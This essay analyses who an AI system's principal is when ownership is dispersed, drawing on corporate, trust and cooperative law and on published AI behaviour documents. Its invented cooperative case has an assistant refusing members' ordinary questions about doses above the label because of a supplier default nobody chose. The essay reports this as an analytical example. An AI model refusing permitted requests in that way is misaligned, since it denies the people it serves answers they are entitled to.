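# Who is the principal when an AI system has thousands of dispersed owners?

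## Owners, principals and control rights

Thousands or even millions of people can own an AI system together. They may hold shares in the company that built it, belong to a cooperative that runs it, or be citizens of a city or country that owns it. They are dispersed owners when each person's stake is too small to decide anything alone. It is then hard to say whose wishes the system should follow, or whose it does follow.

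In an invented case, a cooperative with 40,000 members runs an AI assistant for them. Some members want it to refuse questions about taking a medicine above the labelled dose. Others, including nurses, carers and adults who dislike refusals, want a straight answer. The members have never voted on the matter and the board has never discussed it. Two employees wrote the assistant's instructions, and on medicines they kept the default of the outside company that supplied the model. When a member asks such a question, the assistant refuses, against that member's wishes. It may have followed the cooperative's instructions, since employees wrote them in its name, or it may have followed the supplier's. Most members may also have wanted this refusal without anyone knowing it.

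### Principals, agents and alignment targets

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses standard terms from economics. A principal is the person or body that delegates a task, and an agent is whoever or whatever takes it on. The agent should act on the principal's behalf and follow their instructions or interests. Delegation can fail because the principal has not worked out what they want, because they convey it badly, or because the agent does not turn the goal it received into the right actions.

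When economists study human employees, they mostly worry about incentives, because employees have their own goals and employers cannot watch everything they do. The developers of an AI system have the more basic job of giving it goals. A system's alignment target is the set of wishes, interests or rules that its developers train and instruct it to follow.

Someone other than the principal can set the target. The cooperative may be the principal in every document it signs, while its system's target on medicines is a default chosen by somebody at the supplier. And when the principal is 40,000 people, working out what they want is a political problem even before training begins.

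### Why economists tie ownership to control

An owner usually has two kinds of rights. A cash-flow right is a claim on the money an asset earns. A control right is a legal or practical power to decide what happens to the asset. The LibreTexts chapter *Who Owns a Firm* treats the two together as the basis of ownership, and in a corporation people do acquire them together. But the economic theory of ownership focuses almost entirely on control.

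Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that no contract can cover everything. The parties can list specific rights over an asset. The rest are residual rights of control, and whoever holds them is the owner. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. New information then makes another print run profitable, but the contract doesn't cover one, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to do it. Because the owner can refuse, he can bargain for a larger share of the gain. Both sides anticipate this when they choose how much to invest in the relationship.

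The same reasoning applies to the assistant. If the cooperative rents access to a model and the contract has no clause on medicines, the decision falls to the company that owns the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The members can do little except take their business elsewhere. If the cooperative owns the weights, the cooperative decides. A behaviour document is a written statement of how a model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. It has gaps for the same reason that contracts do, and somebody has to settle the cases its writers did not foresee.

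*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore 1990) reduces an owner's power to one right, the right to exclude others from the asset. In its example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one customer and is useful only on a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. An even three-way split gives the chef 80, which is less than the skill cost, so the chef doesn't learn it. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and has no part in the bargaining. The chef then gets 120 and learns the cuisine. People who work with an asset therefore tend to serve whoever can exclude them from it.

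The engineers who train and instruct a model are in something like the chef's position, since they need access to the weights and the computers. The manager can lock them out, but no single member of the cooperative can. If the theory is right about the chef, we would expect the engineers to lean towards the manager's wishes even where the members are formally the owners.

Hart and Moore's model allows shared ownership. Each owner *i* holds a fraction σ(*i*) of the votes over an asset, and a coalition controls the asset when its members' fractions add up to more than ½. In a cooperative of 40,000 members with one vote each, σ(*i*) is 1/40,000 and control takes 20,001 members. Majority voting is the best arrangement in the model when a group is "key" to the asset, meaning that the asset doesn't make anyone's effort more productive unless more than half of the group takes part. The result is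 a consumer cooperative if the group consists of the customers, and a worker cooperative if it consists of all the workers.

That condition is demanding. Under the model, a person whom the others can replace and who invests no skill or effort should have no control rights at all, at least where the parties could assign ownership by lottery. Most small shareholders fit this description fairly well. However, the model assumes the physical assets are already in place, so it leaves out the money that shareholders put up to buy them. It is better at explaining why control matters than at justifying control by dispersed owners.

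Hart and Moore also state that one party can hold control rights while another holds a claim on profits. A firm that wants a share of another firm's profits can get it by contract. It needs to buy the other firm only if it wants to control that firm's decisions.

### Ownership without control

The two rights had been separating in large companies for decades before economists had this theory. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made the separation of ownership from control famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Means had laid some of the groundwork in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), which distinguishes having interests in an enterprise from having powers over it. When a child inherits a business, for example, the child has the interests while a guardian has the powers. Means argued that shareholders of big corporations had come to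 resemble the child. In practice, whoever could select the board of directors had control.

The Pennsylvania Railroad was the extreme case of dispersed ownership. At the end of 1929 its largest shareholder, an employees' provident and loan association, held 0.34 per cent of the stock. The twenty largest holders together had 2.7 per cent, and none of them was a director or officer. A small shareholder could skip the annual election, vote in person with almost no effect, or sign the vote over to a committee that the management had picked. Since that committee elected the directors, the managers could in effect choose their own successors while owning very little of the stock.

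Shareholder revolts did happen. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 per cent of Standard Oil of Indiana, campaigned to remove its chairman and won with 59 per cent of all outstanding votes. He needed an expensive campaign and the Rockefeller name to do it, and Means doubted whether a less prominent shareholder could have kept control with a stake that size.

Later historians have questioned how general the separation of ownership and control was. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, grant that American public companies vary but still find the separation an appropriate reference point. Fama and Jensen (1983) find the same split between those who decide and those who bear the risk in organisations without shareholders, including partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits. They think it survives partly because specialists manage better, and partly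 because the people who propose and carry out decisions are not the ones who approve and monitor them. If they are right, separation is not wrong in itself, and what matters to owners is whether the people who approve and monitor decisions answer to them.

### Four forms of ownership

Shareholders in an investor-owned company normally receive dividends and cast votes in proportion to their holdings. They elect the directors but, according to the legal reference site FindLaw, cannot run the business from day to day or direct its policy. Companies can also issue shares with unequal votes. When Dodge Brothers sold stock in 1925, four-fifths of the common shares carried no vote for directors, and the bank Dillon Read controlled the $130 million company with an investment of less than $2.25 million.

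A cooperative belongs to the people who use it or work in it. Each member typically has one vote, however much capital they have put in, and the surplus goes into reserves or back to members according to how much they bought, sold or worked. Members are still distant from managers, and the lack of a large shareholder may increase that distance, because no member has a stake big enough to make monitoring worth the effort. According to LibreTexts, cooperatives and mutuals often have so many owners that monitoring is difficult.

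In a trust, trustees hold legal title to the property and must use it for the beneficiaries, who receive the money and usually have no vote. Companies once used trusts to separate control from the right to income. In the voting trusts that Means describes, trustees voted the shares while investors held certificates that entitled them only to whatever the directors paid out. The managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad set up a $90 million company, Pennroad, in this way, and its certificate holders had no power over it even if all of them agreed. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries, so there may be nobody with an owner's claim on the money.

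The government or one of its agencies holds title to a public body, such as a municipal utility or a state fund. A citizen has no share to sell, though people say that the citizens own it. Citizens vote for a legislature or a council, and that vote usually has to reflect their views on schools and taxes as well. In some places they elect the utility's board directly. The money goes into the public budget or lower charges, and is occasionally paid to residents.

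### Four candidates for the principal

When one person owns a model, runs it and writes its instructions, the word "principal" clearly refers to that person. When ownership is dispersed, the word can mean any of the following.

1. The owners as individuals. Each of the 40,000 members has wishes, and the assistant could follow each member's own settings. This works for the tone of its answers. It does not work where the members need one rule for everybody, or where what one member asks for harms another.
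2. The owners as a group. The group has wishes only once some procedure has turned many views into one decision, and different procedures can give different results. Grossman and Hart place control of a corporation here: the shareholders as a group have it, and they delegate it to the board.
3. The legal entity. Henry Ford's family held all the shares of the Ford Motor Company and yet, as Means points out, Ford in law owned no factories. The corporation did. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, describes a firm as the common party to a group of contracts, and the cooperative's contract with its model supplier would indeed name the cooperative and none of its members. An entity can give instructions only through people, though, and the law limits who those people are and what they may order.
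4. Whoever in fact controls the model. Means looked for the people who could pick the board. For a model one would look for the people who can retrain it, rewrite its instructions or cut off access to it. They may be insiders (the managers, founders and staff who run the system from day to day), or they may work for a different company altogether.

The theory of ownership does not settle whether the principal is the owners as a group, whoever controls the asset, or the legal entity. Grossman and Hart treat ownership and control as practically the same thing, so they do not distinguish the owners from the controller. *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1998) objects that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do, and so gives no reason for the legal entity to exist.

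Work on AI alignment has mostly not distinguished between the candidates. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for the entity that creates, operates and controls a system, and say in a footnote that these could be different entities. In the cooperative's case, the supplier created the model, the cooperative operates the assistant, and control is split between them.

### Aligned with whom

Korinek and Balwit's main distinction is between direct alignment, where a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, and social alignment, where its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone the system affects. They also allow for social alignment on smaller scales, within a club, a city or a corporation. The refusal about medicines is therefore a matter of direct alignment if the principal is the cooperative as a legal entity, but of social alignment on the scale of a club if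 the principal is the membership.

The two kinds coincide in the idealised case where society has a complete ranking of the options and itself creates, operates and fully controls the system. Dispersed ownership is awkward because neither condition is likely to hold for the owners as a group.

When a group has no complete ranking of its options, Korinek and Balwit propose that the assistant follow the preferences nearly all members share. Members might all prefer A to B and A to C but split on B versus C, in which case the assistant should never choose B or C when A is available. This is sensible, but they also expect agreement to shrink as groups grow, which would leave more cases to whoever writes the rules.

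LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, goes further and argues that alignment is always relative to a principal and a matter of degree, so one model can be well aligned for its developer and badly aligned for the people it affects. Misalignment can come from a badly specified objective, information the principal lacks, or conflict among principals, and fixing one need not fix the others. A members' vote on medicines might settle who decides, but the members would still have to find out whether the model does what they voted for.

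LaCroix uses "shareholders" to mean everyone who helps to create, deploy or profit from a system, including developers, regulators and end users, and contrasts them with the wider set of "stakeholders" whom the system affects. The cooperative's members, its two employees and its supplier would all count as shareholders in this sense. LaCroix considers the most consequential conflicts to be those between shareholders and people outside that group, whereas a conflict between a system's owners and the staff who run it is a conflict among shareholders.

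That conflict is the subject of a sceptical claim about AI companies. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the idea that shares in an AI company will one day buy their holders moons and galaxies. The idea assumes, among other things, that a very powerful model would do what its owners want, meaning everyone with a share. Sceptics reply that the directors and engineers who write the behaviour document control the model's values, and that most shareholders have no direct way to influence them. On this view, a share carries a right to cash flows but no say over the model's values.

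One commenter in the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies* disagrees, arguing that a change that made a model serve its chief executive would have to get past the alignment team, the shareholders and the government, all of which would object. Others reply that a chief executive appoints the people in key positions and may design the board that is supposed to act as a check. The commenter's best evidence is that several of OpenAI's alignment teams have already quit and founded competitors. But that is evidence about employees, who can take their skills elsewhere. It doesn't show whether shareholders can block or force a change to a behaviour document, which depends on what the law and the company's charter let them vote on, and on how they vote.

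## Who may give orders in law

Shareholders who hold a majority of a company's votes usually cannot give its directors orders. They can replace the directors, and directors who want to keep their seats will often give way. But the directors make the decisions while they are in office. The same is true, with some exceptions, of trustees, the boards of cooperatives and the officials who run public bodies.

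### Shareholders and the board

The classic English case is Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate v Cuninghame, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1906. A Mr McDiarmid owned 1,202 of the company's 2,700 shares and wanted it to sell its assets to another company. At a general meeting, he and his friends passed a resolution for the sale with 1,502 shares, about 56 per cent of the total. The directors opposed the sale and refused to carry it out. McDiarmid sued in the company's name and lost.

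The company's articles of association, its founding rules, gave the directors the power to manage the business. According to Quimbee's *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate Co. Ltd. v Cuninghame*, shareholders could remove a director only by a three-fourths vote. LawBhoomi's *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate Co Ltd v Cuninghame* adds that the directors' powers were subject to regulations made by extraordinary resolution, which required the same majority. So the articles let shareholders overrule the board, but McDiarmid didn't have the votes. Lord Justice Cozens-Hardy compared the directors to managing partners appointed by mutual arrangement among all the shareholders. On that view, a bare majority could not treat the directors as its own agents, because the minority had agreed to the articles too.

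Many British companies now use a standard set of articles under which shareholders can direct the board by special resolution, which requires 75 per cent of the votes. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, has no such default. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise.

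Dispersed owners would find that exception hard to use. A charter can give the board's powers to somebody else. In a close corporation, a small company whose shares do not trade publicly, the charter can even let the stockholders run the business without a board, as the Delaware Code's *Management by stockholders* (2020) provides. The stockholders then take on the liabilities of directors. But Delaware limits a close corporation to 30 stockholders. In an ordinary company, the board must propose any change to the charter and the stockholders must then approve it, so the stockholders cannot take powers away from the directors without the directors' help.

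### How far a bylaw can bind the board

Bylaws, a company's internal rules, look more promising, because Delaware stockholders can change them without the board's consent. In 2008 the pension plan of AFSCME, an American public employees' union, proposed a bylaw for the software company CA that would make the board reimburse the reasonable campaign expenses of any stockholder who ran candidates for a minority of the board's seats and got at least one elected. The American securities regulator asked the Delaware Supreme Court whether stockholders could adopt the bylaw, and whether it would break Delaware law.

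The court answered yes to both. Writing for the court, Jacobs (2008) explained in *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* that bylaws may set the process by which a board decides but may not dictate a particular business decision. A bylaw can be about process even if it costs the company money. For example, stockholders could require directors to meet in person at headquarters, even though the company would have to pay their travel costs. The reimbursement bylaw was about the process of electing directors, so it was a proper matter for stockholders.

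The bylaw was still unlawful as drafted, because it left the directors no room to refuse payment when their duties required them to. The court gave the example of a competitor's allies who win a few board seats in order to pass on trade secrets, then ask the company to reimburse their election expenses. The bylaw would have been unlawful even if a majority of stockholders had adopted it. Its supporters could seek a charter amendment or ask the legislature to change the law. The legislature did so the following year for this kind of reimbursement.

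The court declined to draw a general line between process and substance. A bylaw that said "the model shall answer questions about doses above the label" would very probably be invalid as a matter of substance, since what a product does is an ordinary business decision. A bylaw requiring the board to publish a draft and hold a recorded vote before changing the behaviour document would be much more likely to survive, provided the directors could depart from it when their duties required. Stockholders can thus have some say in how the board decides about refusals, but they cannot make the decision themselves.

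### Contracts with a favoured shareholder

A shareholder can gain powers by contract that a majority of shareholders could not gain by voting. The day before shares in the investment bank Moelis & Company began trading, the company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. The board needed his written consent before taking eighteen kinds of action. It also had to keep his nominees in a majority of its seats, even if he held less than half the votes. Nine years later, a pension fund that owned shares challenged the agreement in court.

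Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, found that the consent rights covered virtually everything the board could do, and held that they violated section 141(a). The test was whether an arrangement substantially removes the directors' duty to use their own best judgement. The company objected that every contract limits a board, since agreeing to buy from only one supplier, for example, prevents it from buying from another. Laster replied that a supply contract is a commercial exchange, whereas this agreement only divided up power inside the company. He allowed Moelis to keep the right to name candidates, but the board did not have to recommend them. He also pointed out that Moelis could have put most of what he wanted in the charter.

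Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers*, effective August 1, 2024. The section lets a company agree with a current or prospective stockholder to take certain actions, to refrain from certain actions, or to get a named person's consent before acting. The board decides the minimum that the stockholder must give in return. A court will not enforce a term that conflicts with the charter, or one that Delaware law would forbid even in a charter.

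On January 20, 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late. As Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (2026), the company could lawfully have put the same provisions in its charter, so they were at most "voidable". Shareholders who wait too long can lose the right to challenge a voidable provision, but not one that is void from the start. The court did not decide whether the agreement violated section 141(a).

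That question no longer matters much for most agreements, because section 122(18) also covers those signed before it took effect, except where a lawsuit was already under way, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026). Shareholders can still challenge how someone uses rights under these agreements in a particular case. But the section has proved broad. Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Applies Moelis Amendment to Enforce Forum Selection in Stockholder Employment Agreement* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, applied it to the employment agreement of Masimo's founder. The court treated the agreement as one about control of the company, and Masimo now has to bring its claims against him in California.

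An AI company could sign a contract that gives its founder a veto over changes to the document describing how its model should behave, or that promises the founder it will retrain the model in a certain way. Dispersed shareholders could in principle sign the same contract, but someone would have to negotiate it for them and the board would have to be willing to agree.

### Public benefit corporations

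Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters name one or more public benefits. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter.

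A ruling on July 29, 2026, shows how much freedom this gives directors. MPower Financing, a student lender, was running short of cash, and a committee of its independent directors accepted a rescue that let two existing lenders raise their stake from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Other stockholders sued. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the highest value reasonably available to stockholders. The Court of Chancery held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, as Greco and Guarnera report in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). It dismissed the case because a balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they are informed, they have no personal stake in it, and some person of sound judgement would approve it. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee had no personal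 stake and challenged only its search for a better price.

The directors of a public benefit corporation must consider more people than those of an ordinary company, but no more people can tell them what to do. Section 365 gives the people whose interests the directors must balance no claim against a director, and only stockholders who together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue over how the directors balance those interests. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 per cent. Stockholders in an unlisted company worth $500 billion would together need $10 billion of shares to sue.

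### Trustees, beneficiaries and enforcers

Trustees owe their beneficiaries stricter duties than directors owe shareholders, yet the beneficiaries cannot tell them how to use their powers. In the English case Re Brockbank (1948), one of two trustees wanted to retire and all the beneficiaries wanted a bank to replace him. The other trustee would not agree, and the judge refused to compel him because the power to appoint a new trustee belonged to the trustees, who had to use their own judgement. The beneficiaries could instead end the trust. Since Parliament changed the rule on appointments in 1996, adult beneficiaries who together own all the trust property can usually choose their trustees, but they still cannot dictate the trustees' other decisions.

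Beneficiaries' power to end a trust comes from Saunders v Vautier (1841). A man had left stock in trust for Daniel Vautier, and the dividends were to accumulate until Vautier turned 25. Vautier asked for everything at 21, and the court ordered the trustees to hand it over because nobody else had any claim to it. The same rule applies to a group of beneficiaries if they are all adults of sound mind and together own the whole benefit. Most American courts will keep a trust going if ending it would defeat an important purpose of the person who set it up.

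The unanimity requirement makes it nearly impossible for dispersed owners to end a trust. If a trust held a model for 40,000 people, 39,999 of them could not end it without the last one's consent. An English court can consent on behalf of children and the unborn, but not on behalf of an adult who refuses.

A charitable trust has no beneficiaries who own the property, so the attorney general enforces it on the public's behalf. In England the Charity Commission also has powers over the trustees. The main obstacle for other purpose trusts has been finding someone to enforce them. For that reason, English courts have mostly refused to recognise them, with a few exceptions such as trusts for the care of an animal. Many American states allow them, and typically the trust document names an enforcer or a court appoints one. The enforcer can sue if the trustees abandon the purpose, but the trustees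 choose among policies that would serve it.

### Matters reserved for members and voters

A cooperative's members elect a board that runs the business, and the matters reserved for the members' own vote are mostly constitutional. Minnesota's law on electric cooperatives is comparatively generous to members. Under the Minnesota Statutes' *Cooperative Electric Association Stockholder Rights*, a petition from 500 members or 5 per cent of them, whichever is fewer, forces a vote at the next annual meeting. If the directors campaign against the petition, its organisers can reply to the members through similar channels at their own expense. Members may also attend most board meetings. But a petition can only concern matters that belong in the articles or bylaws, and the law binds a cooperative only if its members have voted to adopt it.

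Low turnout can make such votes easy to win. A 2017 text of Florida's electric cooperative law, from the Florida House of Representatives, lets 10 per cent of the members call a special meeting and sets the quorum at 1 per cent unless the bylaws set a higher figure. In a cooperative of 40,000 members, 4,000 could call the meeting, and if only 400 came, 201 could carry a motion.

Selling or dissolving a cooperative normally requires a vote of its members. However, a Canadian court approved the sale of Mountain Equipment Co-op without a member vote in 2020, during insolvency proceedings.

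Voters have an even weaker claim to give orders. Many American cities need a popular vote to sell a municipal utility or to borrow for it, and some states let citizens propose laws by petition. Courts in many of those states limit such petitions to legislation and exclude administrative decisions, which would probably include most settings of a public AI system. An election promise also does not become a binding instruction when the party that made it wins. The Greater London Council cut bus and Underground fares in 1981, as the winning party had promised, and the House of Lords struck down the cut. The ruling rested mainly on the council's duties under transport law and to its ratepayers, but several judges added that the council had been wrong to treat the manifesto as binding.

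### What owners can do instead

Owners have powers over whoever runs their asset. The table shows what these powers usually are under each legal form of ownership, though charters, bylaws and local laws can change much of this.

| Power | Shareholders (Delaware) | Beneficiaries of a private trust | Cooperative members | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elect | Elect the directors | Usually none | Elect the board, one vote each | Elect a council or legislature, sometimes a utility's board |
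| Remove | Majority vote | Ask a court; in England, usually by acting together | As the law or bylaws provide | Next election; recall in some places |
| Amend the rules | Bylaws alone; charter if the board proposes it | All together, or through a court | Articles and bylaws | Through representatives; by petition in some places |
| Approve a sale | Mergers and sales of nearly all assets | Usually none | Usually yes | In some cities |
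| Inspect | Certain records, for a proper purpose | Trust accounts and some documents | Records, sometimes board meetings | Freedom of information requests |
| Sue | For breach of duty or unauthorised acts | For breach of trust | For breach of duty | To challenge unlawful decisions, if a court grants standing |
| Leave | Sell the shares | Sell the interest, if the terms allow | Give up membership | Move away |

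Stockholders come closest to giving an order when they remove directors. Holders of a majority of a Delaware corporation's voting shares can dismiss the whole board without giving a reason, and the directors they elect instead can do what the old ones refused to do. If the board is staggered, meaning that stockholders elect it in stages over two or three years, they can dismiss directors only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. The new directors would still have to use their own judgement.

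Inspection and lawsuits are weaker tools for changing a model. Since 2025 Delaware has mostly limited inspection to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so a stockholder is unlikely to see training instructions that never reached the board. A stockholder can sue to stop the company from acting outside its powers, but making a model cautious is well within an AI company's powers. Courts also defer to careful and loyal directors. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls this deference a central feature of the state's law.

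### Agents of the shareholders or fiduciaries of the company

Lawyers and economists have long disagreed about whom directors work for. One view is that directors and managers are the shareholders' agents. Milton Friedman gave the best-known statement of this view in a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*. He argued that a company's executive is an employee of its owners and should run the business as they wish, which will generally mean making as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethics. In his view, an executive who spends company money on a good cause is spending other people's money without asking them.

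The best argument for this view is that it makes directors accountable. A company has no wishes of its own, so directors who claim to serve "the company" can defend almost any decision as good for somebody. Delaware law gives the view some support, because it requires directors of an ordinary company to seek long-term value for the stockholders and lets them consider other groups only as a means to that end. The state's Supreme Court has also called directors the "duly elected and authorized representatives of the stockholders", in a passage that Laster quotes.

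On the opposing view, directors are fiduciaries of the company who must use their own judgement for its benefit, not agents of the shareholders. A legal agent takes instructions from a principal, and shareholders cannot give directors instructions. Jacobs and his colleagues would not let even a majority vote override the directors' duties.

The best argument for such a rule is that shareholders have conflicting interests and a majority might use the company against the minority. Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout extended the argument to other groups in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999). Employees and lenders also put things into a company that they can't easily take out. If shareholders controlled the board directly, they could keep the gains for themselves, so the others would invest less. Hart and Moore's chef holds back from learning a new cuisine for the same reason. Blair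 and Stout propose a board that none of the groups commands.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "principal", which can mean either the person whose instructions an agent follows or the person whose interests it serves. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must serve the shareholders' financial interests but need not follow their instructions. The fiduciary view therefore seems right about who decides, while the agency view is closer to the truth about whose financial interests the directors should consider. For example, directors should consider whether fewer refusals by the AI would sell more subscriptions, whether or not a shareholder asks them to. But they can ignore a shareholder who wants fewer refusals because adults deserve straight answers, even if most other shareholders agree.

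### Who could order a model to refuse less

Suppose somebody wants to give the order "retrain the model to refuse less".

In a Delaware company that owns its model, the board could order a change to the model. In practice the chief executive or a head of research would give the order to the engineers, with authority from the board. A shareholder resolution or bylaw ordering the change would not bind the board. Shareholders could elect directors who favour the change, or vote for a charter amendment if the board proposed one. In a British company with the standard articles, shareholders could order the change directly with 75 per cent of the votes.

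The same people would decide in a public benefit corporation. They would have to weigh the danger to users who might take a dangerous dose against the revenue and the benefit named in the charter, but a court would be unlikely to overturn an informed and disinterested decision either way.

If trustees own the model itself, only they can order it retrained. The beneficiaries of a private trust could all agree to end the trust, take ownership of the model and then have it retrained. In a charitable or purpose trust, an attorney general or enforcer could object if the retraining betrayed the trust's purpose, but could not otherwise insist that the model refuse more or fewer requests. If trustees hold only shares in an AI company, or only a right to elect some of its directors, as Anthropic's trust does, the company's board still gives the order.

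In the cooperative with 40,000 members, the board or its manager could order the two employees to rewrite the assistant's instructions. Neither could order the outside supplier to retrain the model, because the supplier owns the weights and its engineers answer to its own board. The cooperative could ask for a change, rely on any contract clause that covered it, or find another supplier. The members have less direct control. They could elect a new board or petition for a bylaw, but a bylaw about one kind of answer might not count as a governance matter, and no cooperative bylaw would bind the supplier.

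When a public body owns the model, who may give orders depends on the statute that created the body. The statute may give the decision to an agency head, an appointed commission or an elected board, and may or may not let a minister or mayor direct them. The legislature could order a change, such as fewer refusals, by passing a law. A citizen who wanted that change could vote for candidates who promised it, but the winners would still be free to decide otherwise.

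## How a decision by the owners reaches the model

If a board lawfully resolves that its company's model should answer questions about drug doses higher than the label recommends, the model will keep refusing them until employees turn the resolution into text, training data or software settings. Employees make decisions of their own in doing this, and the board will see few of them.

### From resolution to behaviour

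The table sets out the steps, with rough times that vary a good deal between companies.

| Step | Who acts | Usual time | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the behaviour document | Policy and research staff, with senior approval | Days to months | The published text, but not internal guidelines |
| Change the training data and grading | Training engineers, human raters, grading models | Days to weeks | Almost nothing |
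| Train, test and release a new version | Engineers, safety testers, executives | Weeks to months | The model's answers and any test results the company publishes |
| Edit the standing instructions | A few employees of whoever runs the product | Minutes to days | Usually nothing, unless the operator publishes them |
| Give or cut off access to the weights | Executives and security staff | Minutes to days | Nothing, unless the weights are public |

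A change does not have to go through every step. New standing instructions take effect quickly and do not change the model itself. Retraining is slow, but it changes the model for everyone who uses it.

A one-line board resolution won't settle whether the model should answer a user who is probably fifteen, or one who has mentioned wanting to die. The people who write the behaviour document therefore have to decide what the board meant before they edit the document. An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) described instructions that could lead to self-harm as particularly challenging, because helping the user conflicts directly with preventing harm.

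According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Most changes start with public feedback, problems that staff notice, new safety policies or new products. OpenAI also runs public input exercises. A vote by the owners is not among the listed sources of changes, so it would probably have to reach the writers as a change in company policy.

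Outsiders can at least compare successive published versions. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the revision of October 29, 2026 and found, for example, that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects from the level that nobody outside the company can override to one that users can override.

But the published document may not contain the rule an owner cares about. Anthropic can give its Claude models supplementary guidelines on specific issues, and it lists medical advice as an example. These guidelines should never conflict with the constitution, its published document on how Claude should behave, but a company could use such a guideline to change its model's answers about doses without changing the public text. The constitution also does not fully fit some of Anthropic's specialised models, so an owner could not safely assume that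 it describes a model built for pharmacies, for example.

The next step is training. Engineers collect or generate conversations about doses, and people or other models score possible answers against written criteria. Training then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The same sentence in the behaviour document can therefore produce quite different assistants, depending on whether graders mark down every answer without a warning or reward brevity.

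OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not fully match the Model Spec. The document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind the text. Training can accidentally teach something that conflicts with the text. Training also cannot cover every situation in real use. Finally, a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. For example, a model that learns to be frank about common painkillers might become equally frank about drugs for which a small excess is fatal.

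The company then tests the new version and decides whether to release it. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples. The set helps outsiders, but because it is small, it may contain little or nothing about doses. After the October revision, the German site KIberblick noted in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that OpenAI still says its models do not fully reflect the document. It advised readers that they can only find out how closely a model follows the document by using the model.

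An owner could check fairly easily whether the model's behaviour had changed by asking it a few hundred questions about doses before and after a release and counting the refusals. The owner could not tell from the count whether the board's resolution caused a change or whether it was a side effect of something else.

### Standing instructions and access to the weights

An operator is a business or organisation that builds a product on a model. The operator writes standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which the software places before every conversation. The cooperative's two employees could change their assistant's instructions in an afternoon, without retraining the model.

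The members might still find it easier to make the assistant more cautious than less. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should look harder at requests to unlock a behaviour than at requests to be more careful. In one example, about maximum doses of medication, Claude may give a user more latitude when it has good evidence that they are a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pretend to be doctors. New standing instructions would probably be enough if the members voted for more refusals. If they voted for fewer, the assistant could still refuse because of the supplier's training, though instructions that identified verified nurses might help.

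Retraining requires access to the weights. The few people who have it can change the model for everybody, and an outsider who uses the model over the internet usually cannot tell which weights produced an answer. Publishing the weights would let outsiders examine them. But then anyone could retrain a copy, and a later vote by the owners would affect only the copies the owners run themselves.

### How behaviour documents rank principals

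A model may receive conflicting instructions from several people, so its developer has to decide whose come first. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026, and at the end of November still described it as the final authority on its vision for Claude. The constitution uses "principals" to mean those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, operators and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the ranking is not strict. For example, an operator can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn Claude against users' basic interests, and Claude should refuse even Anthropic if it asks for something seriously unethical.

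When principals disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official processes. Anthropic bases this on current laws and norms, which make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and not on any special wisdom of its own. Of the four candidates for the principal, the principal here is the legal entity acting through its proper procedures. An employee who secretly retrained Claude, or a thief who stole its weights, would control the model without being its principal.

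OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 29, 2026 version of the Model Spec, which the company organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and trains the models, developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the work within both sets of limits.

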